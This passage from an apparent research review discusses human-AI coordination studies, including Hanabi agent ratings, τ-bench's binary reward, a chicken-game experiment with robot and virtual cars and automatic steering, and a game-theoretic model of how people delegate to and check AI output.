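Even a score from games with people may not show which partner they want. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play with a rule-based agent called SmartBot and an agent trained by other-play, without telling them which was which. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork. They may have preferred it because an agent that follows written rules is easier to understand. The learned agent is now several years old, so the study can't show how people would rate current ones.

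More recent results are mixed. In Kang and colleagues' Overcooked study, agents trained with state blocking had the highest scores and the highest ratings for smooth coordination. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that the automatic reward was largely unrelated to how people judged the quality of the interaction.

The τ-bench reward is 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. An assistant that changes a booking after ten tedious questions therefore gets the same reward as one that needs two, and a valid but unexpected solution gets 0. People also rated how much effort their answers took, how natural the conversation felt and whether they would use the assistant again.

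Replacing these people with simulated raters doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale, and its overall rating was too high by 18 per cent of the scale.

A payoff table contains only what the designers chose to reward, so it can omit differences between equilibria that matter to a real partner. Suppose two ways of sharing a task both earn 10, but one requires effort that lowers its value to the person by 3. The two equilibria are equally good in the table, but the person values them at 10 and 7. An intervention that selects between them at random would succeed in the test but leave half the users with the worse equilibrium.

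Ratings alone aren't enough either, as the lenient ratings for unresponsive agents in Counter Circuit showed.

### Robot cars and virtual cars

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, tested whether people coordinate differently when the task involves physical objects. They recruited 240 people online and had them play ten rounds of chicken in fixed pairs. Both drivers in each pair were people, and AI only assisted their driving.

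In chicken, two cars approach each other on a single-lane road. A driver who leaves the road to let the other pass slows down by 75 per cent. The bonus for each round started at $1.50 and shrank with time, and a driver who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got nothing. The table shows the structure of the game with invented payoffs.

| | Partner goes straight | Partner swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | 0, 0 | 10, 6 |
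| **Swerve** | 6, 10 | 6, 6 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 0.4, so they crash 16 per cent of the time and each has an expected payoff of 6. If they take turns over several rounds, they average 8.

The experiment varied three things, which gives eight conditions with 15 pairs each:

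- The cars were either palm-sized robots in a model landscape or virtual cars in a similar digital one. Participants knew which they were driving and steered from home through a camera view in their browser.
- Some cars steered away automatically at the last moment if they were about to hit something while on the road. Others only gave a warning.
- Some drivers could send "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" while their car was in the partner's view. Others couldn't communicate.

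Without automatic steering, the results were as follows:

| Cars | Messages | Rounds with a crash | Rounds spent taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | No | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Physical | No | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Virtual | Yes | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Physical | Yes | 10.7% | 24.7% |

Drivers crashed less often with physical cars than with virtual ones. Messages raised turn-taking by 20 percentage points with physical cars but only 2 with virtual ones, so a researcher who tested messages only on the screen would have concluded that they hardly matter. Without messages, drivers took turns less often with physical cars than with virtual ones.

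Shirado and colleagues' explanation is that people swerved later with physical cars, which gave the partner less time to notice the concession and drive on. Messages led people to swerve earlier, and drivers who exchanged them were more likely to give way in return in the next round. In the physical setting, drivers were especially likely to communicate after one of them had given way.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With 15 pairs playing ten rounds each, a difference of 20 percentage points is 30 rounds, and three pairs that took turns throughout could produce that difference. The interaction between physical cars and messages was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but rounds played by the same pair aren't independent evidence. The physical setting was also mild, because nobody could get hurt.

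Automatic steering had a clearer effect. It greatly reduced crashes, and none of the 60 pairs that had it took turns in any of their 600 rounds, with either kind of car and with or without messages. Participants also relied on it to swerve for them. In 61.3 per cent of the cases where drivers without automatic steering gave way, they did so before the distance at which it would have acted. With automatic steering, the figure was 23.5 per cent.

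Suppose automatic steering turns a crash worth 0 to each driver into a late swerve worth 7 to each. Going straight is then better whatever the partner does, so the two pure equilibria in which one driver swerves disappear. Both drivers go straight and get 7, which is more than the 6 they would get in the mixed equilibrium but less than the 8 they would get from taking turns.

Shirado and colleagues conclude that automatic steering makes people more self-centred. By their measure, purely self-interested behaviour rose from 19.4 to 66.6 per cent of cases. But the measure doesn't count swerves that the car makes by itself as considerate behaviour by the driver, so part of the increase follows from the definition. Drivers with automatic steering also earned significantly more. Automatic steering removed the main reason to be considerate, and whether that is a loss when fewer cars crash is a matter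 of judgement. It would be a clearer loss if people went on to drive less considerately in cars without automatic steering, but the experiment didn't test this.

### From individual habits to a whole population

An assistant can also change how people treat others who aren't part of the task. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) models how individual habits of checking AI output could settle into collective equilibria. Hila distinguishes five ways of using an AI system, ranging from accepting an answer only after working through the reasons oneself to accepting answers by default. In between, people audit every answer, develop it with the system, or check only when the stakes are high.

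A person may change strategy after each use. In the model, this depends on how much they trust the system, whether they noticed an error, how much effort checking takes, and their history and disposition. Hila expects three stable patterns: some people keep adjusting how much they delegate, some check selectively, and some gradually come to accept everything.

The last pattern can sustain itself because people who seldom check answers seldom notice errors. Suppose 5 per cent of answers are wrong. Someone who checks every answer finds an error about once in 20 answers, while someone who checks one in ten finds an error about once in 200 and so has much less reason to start checking more often.

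Hila describes careless delegation as a prisoner's dilemma at the collective level. Suppose two colleagues use each other's work, and each careful check gives both of them 2 points but takes 3 points from the person who does it. Each gets 1 if both check and 0 if neither does. If only one checks, that person gets −1 and the other gets 2. Skipping is always better for the individual, so the only equilibrium is that nobody checks. A penalty of more than 1 point for skipping would make checking the better choice, and Hila expects institutions to make this kind of change.

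Disclosure has a different structure in the model, that of a stag hunt with two equilibria. Both members of a small group do best if they both say how they used AI and where their information came from, but if one discloses nothing, the other is better off doing the same. An agreement that both people believe could therefore be enough to reach the better equilibrium.

Hila also gives a formula for the value of delegating when $n$ people do it:

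$$U(n) = \frac{P(n)}{C} + rn,$$

where $P(n)$ is the quality of the results, $C$ is the effort they take and $r$ is the benefit of working the same way as each additional user. Quality falls as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. If effort is 1, quality starts at 10 and drops by 0.05 per user, and $r$ is 0.08, then with 100 users the quality has halved to 5 but the value of delegating has risen from 10 to 13. People would have more reason to delegate even as the results got worse. Hila calls such a state sociotechnical lock-in.

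However, this formula is in tension with the prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, people who delegate do best when everyone else checks, but with the figures above, they do better the more others delegate. If checking also became more beneficial as more people checked, the office would face a coordination problem, and its members could escape by meeting and agreeing to switch together. In a prisoner's dilemma, the office would need a penalty, because each member would still gain by going back to careless delegation after the switch.

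Hila's model ranks the payoffs without measuring them, and Hila presents no data or simulations, so the user types and the three stable patterns are informed guesses. Researchers could test parts of the model by recording how often people check answers, whether they check more after finding an error, and whether they copy their colleagues. The testbeds in earlier sections wouldn't reveal such effects because their scores cover only the players in the game.

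### What small tasks can do that field studies can't

In small tasks, researchers can calculate the equilibria before anyone plays, which let Chasnov and colleagues check people's moves in the cursor game against exact predictions. Nobody knows the payoffs in an office or on a public road well enough to do this, so it would be hard to tell whether people there had reached a bad equilibrium or had goals the researchers didn't know about.

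Games with a program as the partner are also easy to repeat. In Hu and Sadigh's study, the average score of ten people with the plain Hanabi agent had a standard error of 3.35 points. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 11,000 games. A program can play that many without getting tired or learning from earlier games, so researchers can detect small differences between training methods before testing the best ones with people.

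In a simulation, researchers can also change one thing and hold everything else fixed. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked conventions in their trained agents, the decks and the network stayed the same. A person can't forget one convention for a single game and then play the same deck again as if for the first time.

The driving experiment suggests that predictions are most likely to carry over to a real setting when the payoffs leave only one sensible choice. This was the case with automatic steering, and turn-taking disappeared whether or not the cars were physical. Without automatic steering, the game has several equilibria, and how often people took turns depended on whether the cars were physical and whether the drivers could send each other two short messages.
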